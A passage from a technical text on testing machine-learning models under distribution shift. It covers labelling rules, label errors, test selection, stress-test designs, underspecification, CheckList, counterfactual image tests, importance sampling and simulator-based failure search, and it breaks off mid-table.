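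If a team already has some failures, it can look for more like them. Singla, Chegini and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Centric Debugging*, took about 1,000 images that a classifier had got wrong and searched 952,951 web photographs for similar ones. They compared images by the numbers a neural network computes just before its final answer. They were collecting training data, but the same search can find candidates for a test set. The matches shared the kind of object more reliably than the setting, so a search that starts from a frog in snow may return frogs on grass. Some matches for a photograph of a king snake contained no king snake, so copying the original label would have mislabelled them.

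### Writing the labelling rules

Annotators need a definition of each label, even when the label is a simple word. Workers on GeoDE sent in too few photos of stoves until the instructions defined a stove as any electric, gas or induction cooking surface. Barbu and colleagues dropped armbands from ObjectNet because people could not agree on what they were.

The rules also have to state which part of an input the label refers to. An ObjectNet photograph of a banana has one label even if it also shows a table and a bowl, so a classifier that answers "bowl" is wrong. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) retested classifiers on only the part of each picture that contained the labelled object. Accuracy on bananas rose from 26.88% to 70.3%. Across all classes, the gap between ObjectNet and ImageNet narrowed but did not close. Some of the drop in accuracy on ObjectNet therefore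 came from cluttered pictures and a rule that allowed only one answer. A team could have mistaken that part of the drop for an inability to recognise rotated objects.

A language model's answer may be partly right in many ways, so some teams replace the single label with a rubric, a list of grading criteria. In HealthBench, a 2025 test from OpenAI, physicians wrote the criteria for grading answers to health questions. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026) reports the time and money such work takes for AI systems that document medical appointments. Twenty clinicians spent 919 hours over five months on 3,108 accepted rubrics, which is 17.7 minutes per rubric, or about $29.50 at $100 an hour. The clinicians found it hardest to write criteria for treatment plans, who had said what, and the patient's emotions.

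A language model wrote rubrics for the same project at about two cents each, and using them did not reduce agreement on how the tested systems ranked. This result supports using cheap rubrics to compare systems, but it gives weaker support for using them to find failures, because two rubrics can produce the same ranking while both lack the criterion that would have exposed a dangerous mistake.

Writing the test case itself costs more. For *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical test, physicians spent 8 to 16 hours writing each case, and others spent 2 to 4 hours reviewing it. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) estimates that GDPval, OpenAI's collection of professional tasks, cost at least $566,296 to build, or about $430 for each of its 1,320 tasks. The estimate is rough, and it counts only the time spent reviewing tasks, not writing them.

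According to *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026), the experienced programmers who built FrontierCode, a coding test, spent more than 40 hours on each task. The paper's own pipeline turned recorded coding sessions into 242 tasks, with about 1.8 hours of automated work for each. It rejected 28% of the suitable sessions because they failed a check. Projects that are hard to rebuild or grade automatically are probably rarer among the finished tasks than in real programming.

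### Settling disagreements

*Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) describes a typical way to combine opinions. Two physicians independently rated each of 3,600 items, and another physician rated the item if there was no majority. All ten physicians also rated a shared set of 200 items, which made it possible to measure how often they agreed.

Suppose such a scheme is used with two possible labels, and each annotator is wrong 5% of the time, independently of the others. The first two annotators will disagree on 9.5% of items, which will need a third opinion. Only about 0.7% of the final labels will be wrong, with an average of 2.1 opinions per item.

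Annotators' mistakes are rarely independent. If 2% of the items are misleading enough to fool everyone, at least 2% of the labels will be wrong however many people vote. OOD test sets are likely to have many such items, because the team deliberately looks for unusual cases. Voting also hides uncertainty, since a label that won by two votes to one looks the same in the final dataset as a unanimous one. A team can keep the individual votes and report the failure rate separately for the items on which annotators disagreed.

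### Label errors and ambiguous cases

A wrong label makes a correct answer look like a failure. For a task with two possible answers, suppose the model is wrong on a share e of cases and the labels are wrong on a share l, independently. The test then gives

measured failure rate = e × (1 − l) + (1 − e) × l

Label errors limit how low a failure rate a test can measure. If 3% of the labels are wrong, a perfect model has a measured failure rate of 3%. A model that fails 1% of the time has a measured rate of 3.9%, and one that fails 0.5% of the time has a measured rate of 3.5%. The second model fails half as often, but a few hundred test cases are too few to tell the two apart.

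Subtracting the label error rate helps only if the team knows it precisely. If the measured model error rate is 3.9%, the true rate is about 2% if 2% of labels are wrong, and about zero if 4% are. The model's errors may also depend on the label errors. A model trained on labels from the same annotators can learn their mistakes, and a model that reproduced their labels perfectly would score 100% while failing on every mislabelled case.

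A quicker remedy is to check only the cases where the model and the label disagree. In a test of 10,000 cases with a true failure rate of 1% and 3% label errors, that means checking about 390 cases. The method misses cases where the model and the label are wrong in the same way. It also favours the model if the person checking can see which answer the model gave.

Some inputs don't contain enough information to determine the right label. In a preliminary test, people named about 95% of the objects in ObjectNet correctly. The pictures they consistently got wrong showed unusual examples of an object or angles that hid its shape. The labels for those pictures could still be correct, because the worker who took the photograph knew what the object was. A classifier may fail on such a picture because the image lacks the necessary information, which training can't supply.

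Deleting every ambiguous case would make the test easier than real use, where doctors still receive blurred scans. Barbu and colleagues told their checkers to reject a photograph only if it clearly broke the rules. Another option is to keep ambiguous cases in a separate group and count "not sure" as a correct answer, provided the deployed system can give that answer and someone will act on it.

### Removing duplicates and documenting the set

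Duplicate images make a test set look larger than it is. If 400 photographs show 100 scenes four times each, and the model does equally well on all four pictures of a scene, the margin of error is about ten percentage points instead of five. Ramaswamy and colleagues had to remove duplicate images from GeoDE. Labels can also be duplicated. In *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), annotators sometimes drew two boxes around one object, even though the instructions forbade it and the software was designed to prevent it. A detector that found the object once would then appear to have missed a second one.

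Copies shared between the training and test data are worse because the model may have memorised them. Singla and colleagues removed any web photograph that was too similar to a test image, using a threshold based on how similar ImageNet's own training and test images are. Removing exact copies is easy to justify, but a stricter threshold also removes ordinary inputs that resemble the training data. Users will send such inputs too, so the test set becomes harder than real use.

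Documentation lets others judge these choices. A useful record includes where each input came from, what instructions the workers received, how each worker voted, and how many inputs the team rejected and why. The team should also keep the test set from being used in later training. Barbu and colleagues put a red border one pixel wide around every ObjectNet image so that anyone could recognise a copy in a training set, and their licence forbids using the images to adjust a model's parameters. Koh and colleagues provide separate shifted data for tuning models so that developers don't tune on the test set.

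### Choosing which inputs to label

When unlabelled inputs are plentiful and labels are expensive, a team can let an algorithm choose what to label. *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 ways of choosing, including random choice, on 13 neural networks for images, text or Android apps. Each method picked 50, 100, 150 or 200 inputs from a pool. Some pools contained only ordinary test data. In the others, half the inputs came from a shifted distribution, with changes such as added noise, newer apps or different class frequencies. The study covers 1,640 scenarios, counting every combination of method, budget and pool.

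The results for classifiers, averaged over the four budgets, show a sharp conflict between finding failures and estimating accuracy:

| How the method chooses inputs | Failures found per 125 labels | Average error of the accuracy estimate |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 16 | 2.0 percentage points |
| Inputs that differ from one another | 16 | 2.2 percentage points |
| Inputs on which the network is least confident | 59 | 36 percentage points |
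| Inputs that produce surprising activity inside the network | 105 | 73 percentage points |

The surprise method compares the network's internal activity on an input with its activity on training examples, and is more likely to select inputs that lie close to examples of a different class. It found nearly seven times as many failures as random selection. But about 84% of the inputs it selected were failures, so anyone who took them as typical would have thought a good network was wrong most of the time. The 105 failures it found also fell into only about ten clusters, and Zhang and colleagues treat each cluster as one underlying fault.

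For networks that predict steering angles, choosing inputs to maximise neuron coverage found 66 large errors, the most of any method tested, compared with 38 for random choice. It also gave the worst accuracy estimates. Neuron coverage may therefore be more useful for choosing which inputs to label than for measuring how complete a test is.

Zhang and colleagues report that DeepEST, the method that samples suspicious inputs more often and then corrects its estimate, has an average error of 22.7 percentage points on classifiers. This seems to contradict the earlier results for DeepEST, but Zhang and colleagues probably left out the correction, so their result doesn't refute the method. In one of their experiments with handwritten digits, about 28% of the inputs DeepEST selected were failures, while the network's real failure rate was 1.3%. The difference is almost exactly the 26-point error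 they report for that experiment.

Each way of choosing inputs depends on an assumption about the shift. Random choice relies only on the pool resembling real use. Choosing by low confidence relies on the network being unsure where it is wrong, so it will miss a fox that the network confidently classifies as a dog. Surprise methods can miss a failure if the network's activations resemble those for ordinary training data. In this study the ranking of the methods changed little between types of shift, but the networks were small and every pool already contained the shifted inputs, which no method could have chosen otherwise.

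A team can also choose inputs in rounds. Nguyen and Nguyen (2023), in *Efficient Failure Pattern Identification of Predictive Algorithms*, use each batch of new labels to predict where other failures lie. The next batch mixes inputs close to known failures with inputs from unexplored parts of the pool. They look for groups of similar failures because these reveal a systematic weakness better than isolated mistakes do. The user has to decide what counts as similar and how many failures make a group. They point out that two medical experts could reasonably interpret the same group of misclassified brain scans differently.

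The simplest plan for a team that wants both a failure rate and a list of weaknesses is to split the labelling budget. The team can label a random sample to estimate the failure rate, choose the remaining examples to find failures, and keep the two sets of results separate.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

Some methods try to estimate accuracy without new labels. The simplest averages the model's confidence over the new inputs, so an average confidence of 85% becomes an estimated accuracy of 85%. This works if the model is calibrated on those inputs, meaning that it is right on 85% of the cases where its confidence is 85%. A team can check calibration on a held-out test set from the original distribution, but the model may not stay calibrated after a shift.

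A variant uses a confidence threshold. Suppose a model is right on 90% of a held-out test set. The team finds the confidence level that 90% of the held-out inputs exceed, then measures what share of inputs from a new hospital exceed the same level. If 82% do, the estimated accuracy there is 82%. The method assumes that confidence falls as much as accuracy does. It fails if a new scanner raises the model's confidence without improving its accuracy.

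Other methods compare several models. Whenever two models give different answers to a question with one right answer, at least one of them is wrong. If they disagree on a share d of the inputs, their average failure rate must therefore be at least d ÷ 2. This bound holds under any shift. With two possible answers, the exact relation is

average failure rate = d ÷ 2 + share of inputs on which both models are wrong

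The last term can't be measured without labels, so an estimate has to rely on an assumption about it, such as that the two models make mistakes independently. This assumption is often false for models trained on the same data. In the blood-test example, every model could learn to tell students from older men. The models would then agree on almost every new patient, and all of them would give a healthy older man the same wrong diagnosis.

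No method of this kind can work for every shift. If cats and dogs swap names, as in the earlier example, neither confidence nor agreement changes, although nearly every answer is wrong. These estimates are most useful for deciding where to collect labels, such as the hospital where confidence has dropped furthest. Before relying on an estimate, a team can check it by labelling a small random sample from the new setting. With 100 labels and a true accuracy of 85%, the margin of error is about seven percentage points, which is small enough to reveal a badly wrong estimate.

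## Designing stress tests

To design a stress test, a team starts with a requirement, such as equal accuracy on dark and light skin, and looks for inputs that would reveal a violation. D'Amour and colleagues describe three designs, which they call stratified, shifted and contrastive evaluations.

| Design | Form of the data | Quantity computed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores by subgroup (stratified) | An ordinary test set, split by one feature | Accuracy in each subgroup | Skin photographs split by skin type |
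| Scores on shifted data (shifted) | A test set from a changed distribution | Accuracy compared with the original test set | Retinal photographs from a new type of camera |
| Matched pairs (contrastive) | Versions of the same input that differ in one feature | Change in the model's output within each pair | The same sentence about a man and about a woman |

### Subgroups, shifted data and matched pairs

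A subgroup test needs no new inputs, but someone must have recorded the feature that defines the subgroups. The team computes

accuracy in a subgroup = correct answers in the subgroup ÷ cases in the subgroup

Scores on small subgroups are noisy. D'Amour and colleagues tested models for skin conditions across skin types, which are defined by how skin reacts to sunlight. They used 2,619 images of type III but only 109 of type V. If a model were right on 70% of each, the margin of error would be about two percentage points for type III and nine for type V, so a five-point gap between them could easily be due to chance.

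For a test on shifted data, the team either alters every input and keeps its label, or collects new inputs under different conditions. It then computes

drop = accuracy on the original data − accuracy on the shifted data

ImageNet-C adds artificial damage such as blur, noise or simulated snow to ImageNet's test images. ResNet-50, a widely used older image classifier, scored 75.9% on the original images, 60.7% after the strongest change in brightness and 19.7% after the strongest pixelation. Each altered image keeps its original label, on the assumption that it still shows the same thing, but with enough pixelation a person couldn't name the object either.

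Both of these designs average over many cases, and an average can hide changes that cancel out. Suppose a team changes the recorded sex in 1,000 patient records and a diagnostic model changes its answer on 100 of them, 50 from right to wrong and 50 from wrong to right. Accuracy stays the same, but one patient in ten now gets a different diagnosis. A matched-pair test counts all 100 changes, and it doesn't need labels if the team knows the answer should not change.

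D'Amour and colleagues used matched sentences to test whether language models associate professions with a gender. The models rated how similar two sentences are, and the quantity computed was

gap = similarity of "a woman is walking" and "a doctor is walking" − similarity of "a man is walking" and "a doctor is walking"

If a model gives 0.70 for the woman and 0.80 for the man, the gap is −0.10, and the model associates doctors more with men. Across many professions, the correlation between this gap and the share of women in each profession in the United States ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 between models that differed only in their random seeds.

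### Underspecification

A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many different models with nearly equal held-out scores. D'Amour and colleagues illustrate this with a standard epidemic model that has two unknowns: β, the rate at which an infected person infects others, and D, the average number of days a person stays infectious. Infections at first grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so early data determine only that difference. The growth rate is 0.2 per day if β = 1.2 and D = 1, and also if β = 0.3 and D = 10. Both versions fit the first weeks equally well, but infections peak at about 1.5% of the population with D = 1 and at about 30% with D = 10.

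Training data leave many of a neural network's millions of parameters undetermined, so the model's behavior on unfamiliar inputs can depend on arbitrary details such as the random seed. The skin model that relied on surgical ink had a different problem. Ink predicted the label in its training data, so retraining with another seed would probably have produced the same flaw. A team can distinguish the two problems by training several models and stress testing them all. If every model does badly, the team probably needs different training data. If the results vary widely, the training procedure is underspecified.

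D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 ResNet-50 classifiers that differed only in their random seed. They also made 30 versions of BiT, a larger model already trained on 300 million images, by varying only the last stage of its training. The spread in this table is the standard deviation across models, in percentage points.

| Test images | ResNet-50 accuracy | Spread | BiT accuracy | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
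| Original ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 | 86.2% | 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 | 55.5% | 0.8 |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 | 46.2% | 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 | 51.5% | 0.8 |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 | 72.3% | 0.2 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 | 52.0% | 0.5 |

The ResNet-50 models' scores varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on the originals. Two training runs could easily score 17% and 22% on the pixelated images. Even when their scores were close, the models often failed on different images. Pairs of ResNet-50 models gave different answers on 51% of the ObjectNet photographs, compared with 25% of the ImageNet photographs of the same classes.

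In the medical experiment, D'Amour and colleagues compared ten models that detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The models differed only in the random starting values for the last stage of training. The probability that a model ranks a diseased eye above a healthy one varied more between models on 287 images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the 3,712 images of the standard test set. The smaller number of images probably doesn't explain the difference (p = 0.007). Two of the models were similarly calibrated on the four familiar camera types but clearly differed on the new one. If a clinic referred every patient above a fixed confidence level, the number of referrals could depend on which training run produced its model.

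### Repeating the tests after retraining

A stress test result therefore applies only to the trained model that was tested, and the team has to repeat the test after retraining. Given the spread measured for pixelated images, two models that differ only in the seed can easily score up to 6.7 points apart. If a team adds new training data, retrains once and finds that accuracy on pixelated images has risen by five points, the new data may have had no effect. Training five models with the new data and five without would reduce the margin of error to about three points, but it would require five times as much training.

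A team could also train many models and keep the one that does best under stress, but the best model on pixelated images may be no better than average on blurred ones, because D'Amour and colleagues found that scores on different stress tests were only weakly correlated. D'Amour and Heller (2021), in *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, advise developers to write down a stress-testing protocol for any system intended for real use. They expect developers to revise it as the requirements and the world change.

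Readers of published stress tests can also mistake a result about one model for a result about a whole technology. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021) describes a 2017 stress test of models that answer questions about a text. Researchers kept citing its results as evidence about deep learning in general, although the best models of 2019 made about half as many errors on the same test.

### Behavioural checklists for language systems

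Search algorithms can generate stress cases automatically, but people can also write them by hand. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method that organises this work in a grid. Each row is a capability, such as handling negation, names, typing errors or the order of events, and each column is one of three types of test, shown here for a system that classifies the sentiment of a text.

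| Test type | What the tester writes | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | Simple sentences with known answers | "The food is not poor" is positive or neutral |
| Invariance | A real message with an irrelevant detail changed | Replacing "Cuba" with "Canada" leaves the sentiment the same |
| Directional expectation | A real message with an addition whose effect is known | Adding "You are lame" does not make the sentiment more positive |

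Invariance and directional tests compare the model's outputs on matched pairs of messages, so the messages don't need labels. To produce many sentences, the tester writes a template with gaps and a list of words for each gap. For example, five ways to negate a verb, six verbs and ten nouns give 300 sentences.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested commercial sentiment systems from Microsoft, Google and Amazon in 2019. Microsoft's system failed on 18.8% of sentences such as "The food is not poor", Amazon's on 29.4% and Google's on 54.2%. All three failed on at least 90% of sentences with the negation at the end, such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." Language models have improved a lot since then, so these failure rates are mainly of historical interest.

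BERT, a research model, correctly classified 91.5% of the sentences containing negation in its usual test set, but it failed on 84.8% of the stress-test sentences with negation at the end. Evidently, a model could classify most of the usual sentences without understanding that construction. Another test gave BERT pairs of statements such as "John is not a doctor, Mary is" and asked who the doctor was. It wrongly chose the man 89.1% of the time when the doctor was a woman, but wrongly chose the woman only 3.2% of the time when the doctor was a man. The average of these error rates, about 46%, would have looked like guessing.

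The method takes little time. In a session of about five hours, the Microsoft team responsible for the sentiment system thought of roughly 30 tests and ran about 20 of them. The team had already tested its system extensively, but it still found many new bugs. Ribeiro and colleagues also gave 18 people two hours to test a model that recognises duplicate questions. They divided them into three equal groups:

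| Help given | Tests written | Cases per test | Serious bugs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8 | 7 | 2.2 |
| List of capabilities | 10.2 | 5 | 5.5 |
| List of capabilities and templates | 13.5 | 198 | 6.2 |

Most of the improvement came with the list. Templates multiplied the number of cases by about 40 but added less than one serious bug per person. With six people in each group, that difference could be chance. A small gain is plausible because 200 sentences from one template mostly test the same thing.

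As with other hand-picked cases, the failure rate on a template doesn't estimate how often users will see a failure. Passing a simple test is also weak evidence that a system is free of failures. The commercial systems correctly rated sentences such as "I am a black woman" as neutral, but Ribeiro and colleagues point out that this shows only that the systems were not unfair enough to fail such simple tests.

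### Artificial corruptions and natural shifts

Many stress tests for images use artificial corruptions, because a computer can easily add blur or noise to any number of labelled images. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) evaluated 204 ImageNet classifiers in 213 test conditions to see whether models that withstand these corruptions also do well on unaltered photographs from a different source.

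More accurate classifiers tend to score higher on every test set, so raw scores would have exaggerated the connection. Taori and colleagues therefore measured

effective robustness = accuracy on shifted data − accuracy expected from the score on the original data

The expected accuracy comes from a curve fitted to ordinary models. If models that score 80% on the original images usually score 70% on the shifted ones, a model that scores 80% on the original images and 75% on the shifted ones has an effective robustness of five percentage points.

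One of the natural shifts was ImageNetV2, a test set that researchers collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure. Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with robustness to corruptions, so one explains about 6% of the variation in the other. Its correlation with robustness to adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes calculated to fool a model, was −0.05. A team choosing between two equally accurate classifiers would have learned little from a corruption test about which would do better on ImageNetV2.

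Blur and brightness changes predicted robustness to natural shifts better than most other corruptions, but training on blurred or brightened images did not make models substantially more robust to those shifts. Training on artificially altered images did help with pictures of paintings and sculptures, where one combination of methods had an effective robustness of 11.2 points. Larger and more varied training data helped most often, though one model trained on 300 million images gained nothing.

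Taori and colleagues studied seven natural shifts and models from 2020 or earlier, so the correlations may differ for other shifts or newer models. Corruption tests are still useful when the corruption will occur in deployment. If rain will blur a delivery robot's camera, for example, the team needs to know how the model handles blur.

### Counterfactual stress tests

In *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) argue that testing a model on images with simple changes, such as altered brightness or contrast, can overstate its robustness, because developers often make the same changes to training images. The model may have learned to ignore those changes without having learned to handle a new medical scanner, whose images differ in more than brightness and contrast.

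Their alternative is to generate the image that another scanner would have produced of the same patient. They trained a generative model on chest X-rays, each labeled with the scanner type and the patient's recorded sex. The model converts an X-ray into a set of numbers, then turns the same numbers back into an image after the tester changes the scanner type. Reusing the numbers is meant to preserve the patient's anatomy.

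To check the method, Stammel and colleagues trained 18 pneumonia classifiers, nine on images from one type of scanner and nine on images from another. They compared the change in each classifier's score on generated images with the change on real images from the other type of scanner, matched for age and pneumonia. They did the same for recorded sex, and for scanner type and recorded sex together.

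| Shift | Correlation with the real change: generated images | Correlation with the real change: best simple alteration |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner | 0.93 | 0.30 |
| Recorded sex | 0.85 | About 0.47 |
| Both | 0.95 | 0.44 |

Scores fell on real images from one scanner and rose on real images from the other. The generated images reproduced both changes, while the simple alterations underestimated the fall and did not reproduce the rise.

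The correlation of 0.93 overstates how well the method compared classifiers. The generated images put about 75% of all pairs of scanner results in the right order. Someone who knew only which scanner would lower the scores, and guessed the order of the classifiers within each group, would get about 76% right. The test therefore predicted well which shift would lower scores, but these figures give little evidence that it could predict which classifier's score would drop most. It did better for recorded sex, ordering about 85% of pairs correctly.

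For mammograms, the correlation was 0.69. The method predicted the direction of the change in 96% of combinations of model and scanner but underestimated its size. The simple alterations might have done better at other strengths, since Stammel and colleagues tried only one strength of each.

The generative model requires images from the target scanner but not diagnoses for them. This can save a hospital much of the cost of labelling, but the model can't be used to test for a scanner that nobody has images from. It also relies on correct assumptions about which features affect the image. If one scanner was used mainly in emergency rooms, the generated images might include signs of emergency care as well as the look of the scanner.

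### Stresses that interact

A real image can be dark, blurred and badly framed at once. Arif, Botoeva and Hartung (2026), in *TESTIFAI*, point out that a lane detector may cope with fog and with motion blur but fail when it meets both. They give an example in which a classifier is right on 90% of images after a change in contrast, 80% after a change in scale and 70% after blurring. If the three effects are independent, it will be right on

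0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 50.4%

of images with all three changes. But the effects may not be independent. If the same difficult images cause all the failures, accuracy could be as high as 70%. If each change causes failures on different images, accuracy would be 40%, and it could be lower still if the changes together defeat the classifier on images where each alone does not.

Testing every combination of changes takes many runs. Three changes at six levels each, where the lowest level means no change, make 216 combinations. TestifAI runs the 91 combinations that include at most two changes, fits a statistical model to the results and predicts the other 125. On five image and language tasks, Arif and colleagues report an overall error of less than 7%, with 60–80% fewer runs of the tested model.

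When all three changes were at least moderately strong, the average prediction error was higher than the overall figure, reaching as much as 10.9 points. A team most needs predictions for these combinations because it has tested none of them. Tests of two changes may not reveal a failure that occurs only when three coincide, although Arif and colleagues found that adding a modest number of three-change tests improved the predictions.

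Like a covering array, TestifAI combines only the changes the team has listed. Some combinations also produce images that no one could recognise. Arif and colleagues tried to filter these out with an automatic measure of realism, but recognisable and unrecognisable images sometimes received the same score.

### The analogy with accelerated testing

Engineers can sometimes use failures under extreme stress to predict reliability in ordinary use. In accelerated testing, they raise the load on a sample of parts, record when the parts fail and calculate how long such parts would last under a normal load. For failures caused by a chemical reaction that speeds up with heat, the usual formula is

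speed-up = exp[(E ÷ k) × (1 ÷ normal temperature − 1 ÷ test temperature)]

Temperatures are in kelvin, k is Boltzmann's constant, and E, the activation energy, describes how strongly the reaction depends on heat. If E is 0.7 electronvolts, a chip ages about 78 times as fast at 125 °C as at 55 °C, so 1,000 hours of testing correspond to almost nine years of use. If E is 0.5 electronvolts, the same test corresponds to only about two and a half years. The prediction therefore depends on knowing which reaction destroys the chip.

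In a stress test on a neural network, the team raises the level of blur or noise until the model fails. Goldman and Tsotsos argue that this method can't provide strong evidence of a vision model's reliability.

| Premise | Electronic part | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| The test sample represents what will be in use | Engineers pick parts at random from production | The team picks or alters the inputs by hand |
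| High and normal loads cause the same kind of failure | Engineers can inspect failed parts for the same damage | Heavy blur may cause different mistakes from light blur |
| A known formula relates load to failure | Physics or chemistry often supplies one | No formula converts accuracy under blur into accuracy with a new camera |
| Engineers know the failure mechanisms and can separate them | Physical modelling often makes this possible | Many unknown mechanisms probably interact |

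Testing could in principle reveal the mechanisms, but Goldman and Tsotsos point out that the tests are themselves biased. A team that tests an animal classifier only on well-lit photographs may learn a lot about its mistakes without discovering that it fails in the dark.

A team can avoid extrapolating if it knows how often each level of stress occurs. Suppose 90% of a camera's images are sharp, 9% are slightly blurred and 1% are badly blurred, and the model fails on 1% of the sharp images, 3% of the slightly blurred ones and 20% of the badly blurred ones. Its overall failure rate is then 0.9% + 0.27% + 0.2%, or about 1.4%. This is the failure-rate formula with levels of blur as the conditions. To use it, the team must measure blur in real images and test with artificial blur that affects the model in the same way as real blur.

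### Test sets built from a model's failures

Some teams make a test harder by keeping only the inputs that a particular model gets wrong. Bowman explains that the score on such a set doesn't measure ability, because any model that makes mistakes will score zero on a set made up only of those mistakes. Similar models will also score badly, whatever their real accuracy.

Suppose models A and B each fail on 100 of 10,000 typical inputs, a failure rate of 1%. A team builds a test set from the 100 inputs that A got wrong, so A scores 0% on it. If B fails on half of those inputs, it scores 50%, and if it fails on only one, it scores 99%. B looks far better than A only because the team chose inputs that A got wrong.

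ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified, shows this effect. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on it. Among more accurate models, each additional point on ImageNet came with at least eight more points on ImageNet-A. Something similar happened with Swag, a common-sense test filtered to be hard for existing language models. The best model scored 59% when the test came out, compared with 85% for a human expert. Two months later, BERT scored 86%.

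Selecting examples that a model appears to fail on also selects mislabeled ones. If a model fails on 1% of inputs and 3% of the labels are wrong, about three quarters of its apparent failures are label errors. Bowman similarly points out that when people reasonably disagree about some questions, a careful person will sometimes differ from the majority, so someone could build a test set on which that person scores 0%.

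These sets are still useful for finding weaknesses and checking repairs, but it's easy to overestimate how much a repair helped. Suppose a developer saves 1,000 prompts to which a language model gave harmful answers, and the next version gives harmful answers to 200 of them. The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because language models can answer the same prompt differently each time, and the old version might have given only 600 harmful answers on a second attempt. The set also excludes prompts that the old version answered safely, so it can't reveal new failures on those. These results also don't measure how often users would receive a harmful answer. That is one reason to compare results on hard prompts with results on replayed conversations, as OpenAI has done.

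## Searching for failures automatically

People chose the conditions and inputs for most of the tests described so far. A computer can do some of this work by searching a simulator for events that lead to a failure, finding groups of existing test cases on which a model does badly, or generating new inputs. People still have to decide what the computer may vary and usually have to check what it finds.

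### Adaptive stress testing

Some failures develop over time, as a car or aircraft interacts with its surroundings. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) searched a simulator for the most likely sequence of events that ends in a failure. They tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots how to avoid other aircraft. They looked for near mid-air collisions, which *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) defines as two planes passing within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other.

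A search that ignores how likely each scenario is can almost always find a crash. Lee and colleagues give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the wrong lane at the last moment. No driver could avoid that crash, so developers would learn little from it.

The search works by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. At each time step, the program chooses a disturbance, such as a gust of wind or a move by another vehicle. A model of the surroundings gives the probability of each disturbance, and the program receives

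reward = sum of log P(disturbance) + bonus if the run ends in a failure − miss distance if it does not

The miss distance measures how close the run came to a failure, so the program can improve its search before it finds one. Adding the logarithms of probabilities has the same effect as multiplying the probabilities. Suppose one run reaches a collision through a single event with a probability of 1 in 10,000, and another through three events with probabilities of 1 in 100 each. The logarithms add up to −9.2 for the first run and −13.8 for the second, so the search favours the first.

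Lee and colleagues received ACAS X as finished software whose internal state they could not see. Their program therefore chose the seeds of the simulator's random number generator rather than the disturbances themselves. The same seeds always produce the same run, so developers can replay any failure. The method needs no knowledge of how the system works inside, so it is equally suitable for a neural network.

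A variant runs two systems side by side and rewards the search program when one fails and the other does not. Lee and colleagues used it to compare ACAS X with the older system it was due to replace. After retraining a model, a team could use it to look for failures that the previous version did not have.

The most likely path to a failure may not belong to the most common kind of failure. Suppose one path to a collision has a probability of one in a million, while 10,000 variations of another collision each have a probability of one in 100 million. The second kind of collision is 100 times as common, but the search would report the first. The search also treats all failures as equally severe and, after finding one, looks only for a likelier path.

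### Importance sampling

Adaptive stress testing does not estimate how often failures happen. Importance sampling can. The team makes dangerous events more common in the simulator than in real traffic, then gives each run a weight that corrects for the change:

weight of a run = P(run in real traffic) ÷ P(run in the test)

estimated crash rate = sum of the weights of runs that crash ÷ number of runs

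Suppose another car cuts in sharply on one trip in 10,000, and the team makes this happen on half of its 1,000 simulated trips. Each of those 500 trips has a weight of 0.0001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.0002. If 100 of them end in a crash and none of the other trips do, the estimated rate is 100 × 0.0002 ÷ 1,000 = 0.00002, or one crash in 50,000 trips. With cut-ins at their real frequency, the team would have needed about 50,000 trips to see one crash.

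Each of the 500 trips without a cut-in has a weight of about 2, so one crash among them would have made the estimate about 100 times higher. The method is right on average as long as every kind of run that can end in a crash has some chance of appearing in the test, but a single estimate can still be badly wrong if the team has made the wrong events common.

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Nature, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues used reinforcement learning to decide which events to make common in simulated driving tests. The simulated cars around the tested car drove normally most of the time but made dangerous moves at selected moments. Nearly all moments of driving carry no risk of a crash, so the researchers trained the simulated cars only on the critical ones, which removed 99.78% of the time steps from the training data in one experiment.

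That experiment used 400-metre drives on a simulated two-lane highway. The tested car crashed in 0.32% of the drives, about 20,000 times as often as in simulated normal traffic, and the weights corrected for the difference. To estimate the crash rate to within 30%, the method needed an average of 91,000 drives, compared with 190 million in normal traffic, a speed-up of about 2,100 times. For 25-kilometre trips on a three-lane highway, the speed-up was about 940 times. Feng and colleagues also simulated 234 million drives in normal traffic, and the crash rate matched the method's estimate within the precision of the two estimates.

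### DreamTest

A single simulator run can take tens of seconds, so it helps to predict which runs are likely to fail. DreamTest does this for agents trained by reinforcement learning. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DREAMTEST*, use the log of an agent's training to build a world model, a neural network that predicts what the agent will do and how its surroundings will respond. Given a new starting set-up, such as a layout of parked cars, the world model generates several possible episodes. At each step it estimates the chance that the episode ends there and the chance that such an ending is a failure. DreamTest multiplies the two, adds up the products over the episode and averages the totals:

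score = average over episodes of the sum over steps of P(episode ends at this step) × P(failure if it ends here)

A search algorithm then looks for high-scoring set-ups, and the team runs 50 of them in the real simulator. Xu and colleagues counted only failures that were not already in the training log. The table compares the best combination of DreamTest and a search algorithm with the best rival combination. The rivals predict failure from the set-up without generating an episode.

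| Task | New failures per 50 runs: DreamTest | New failures per 50 runs: best rival |
|---|---|---|
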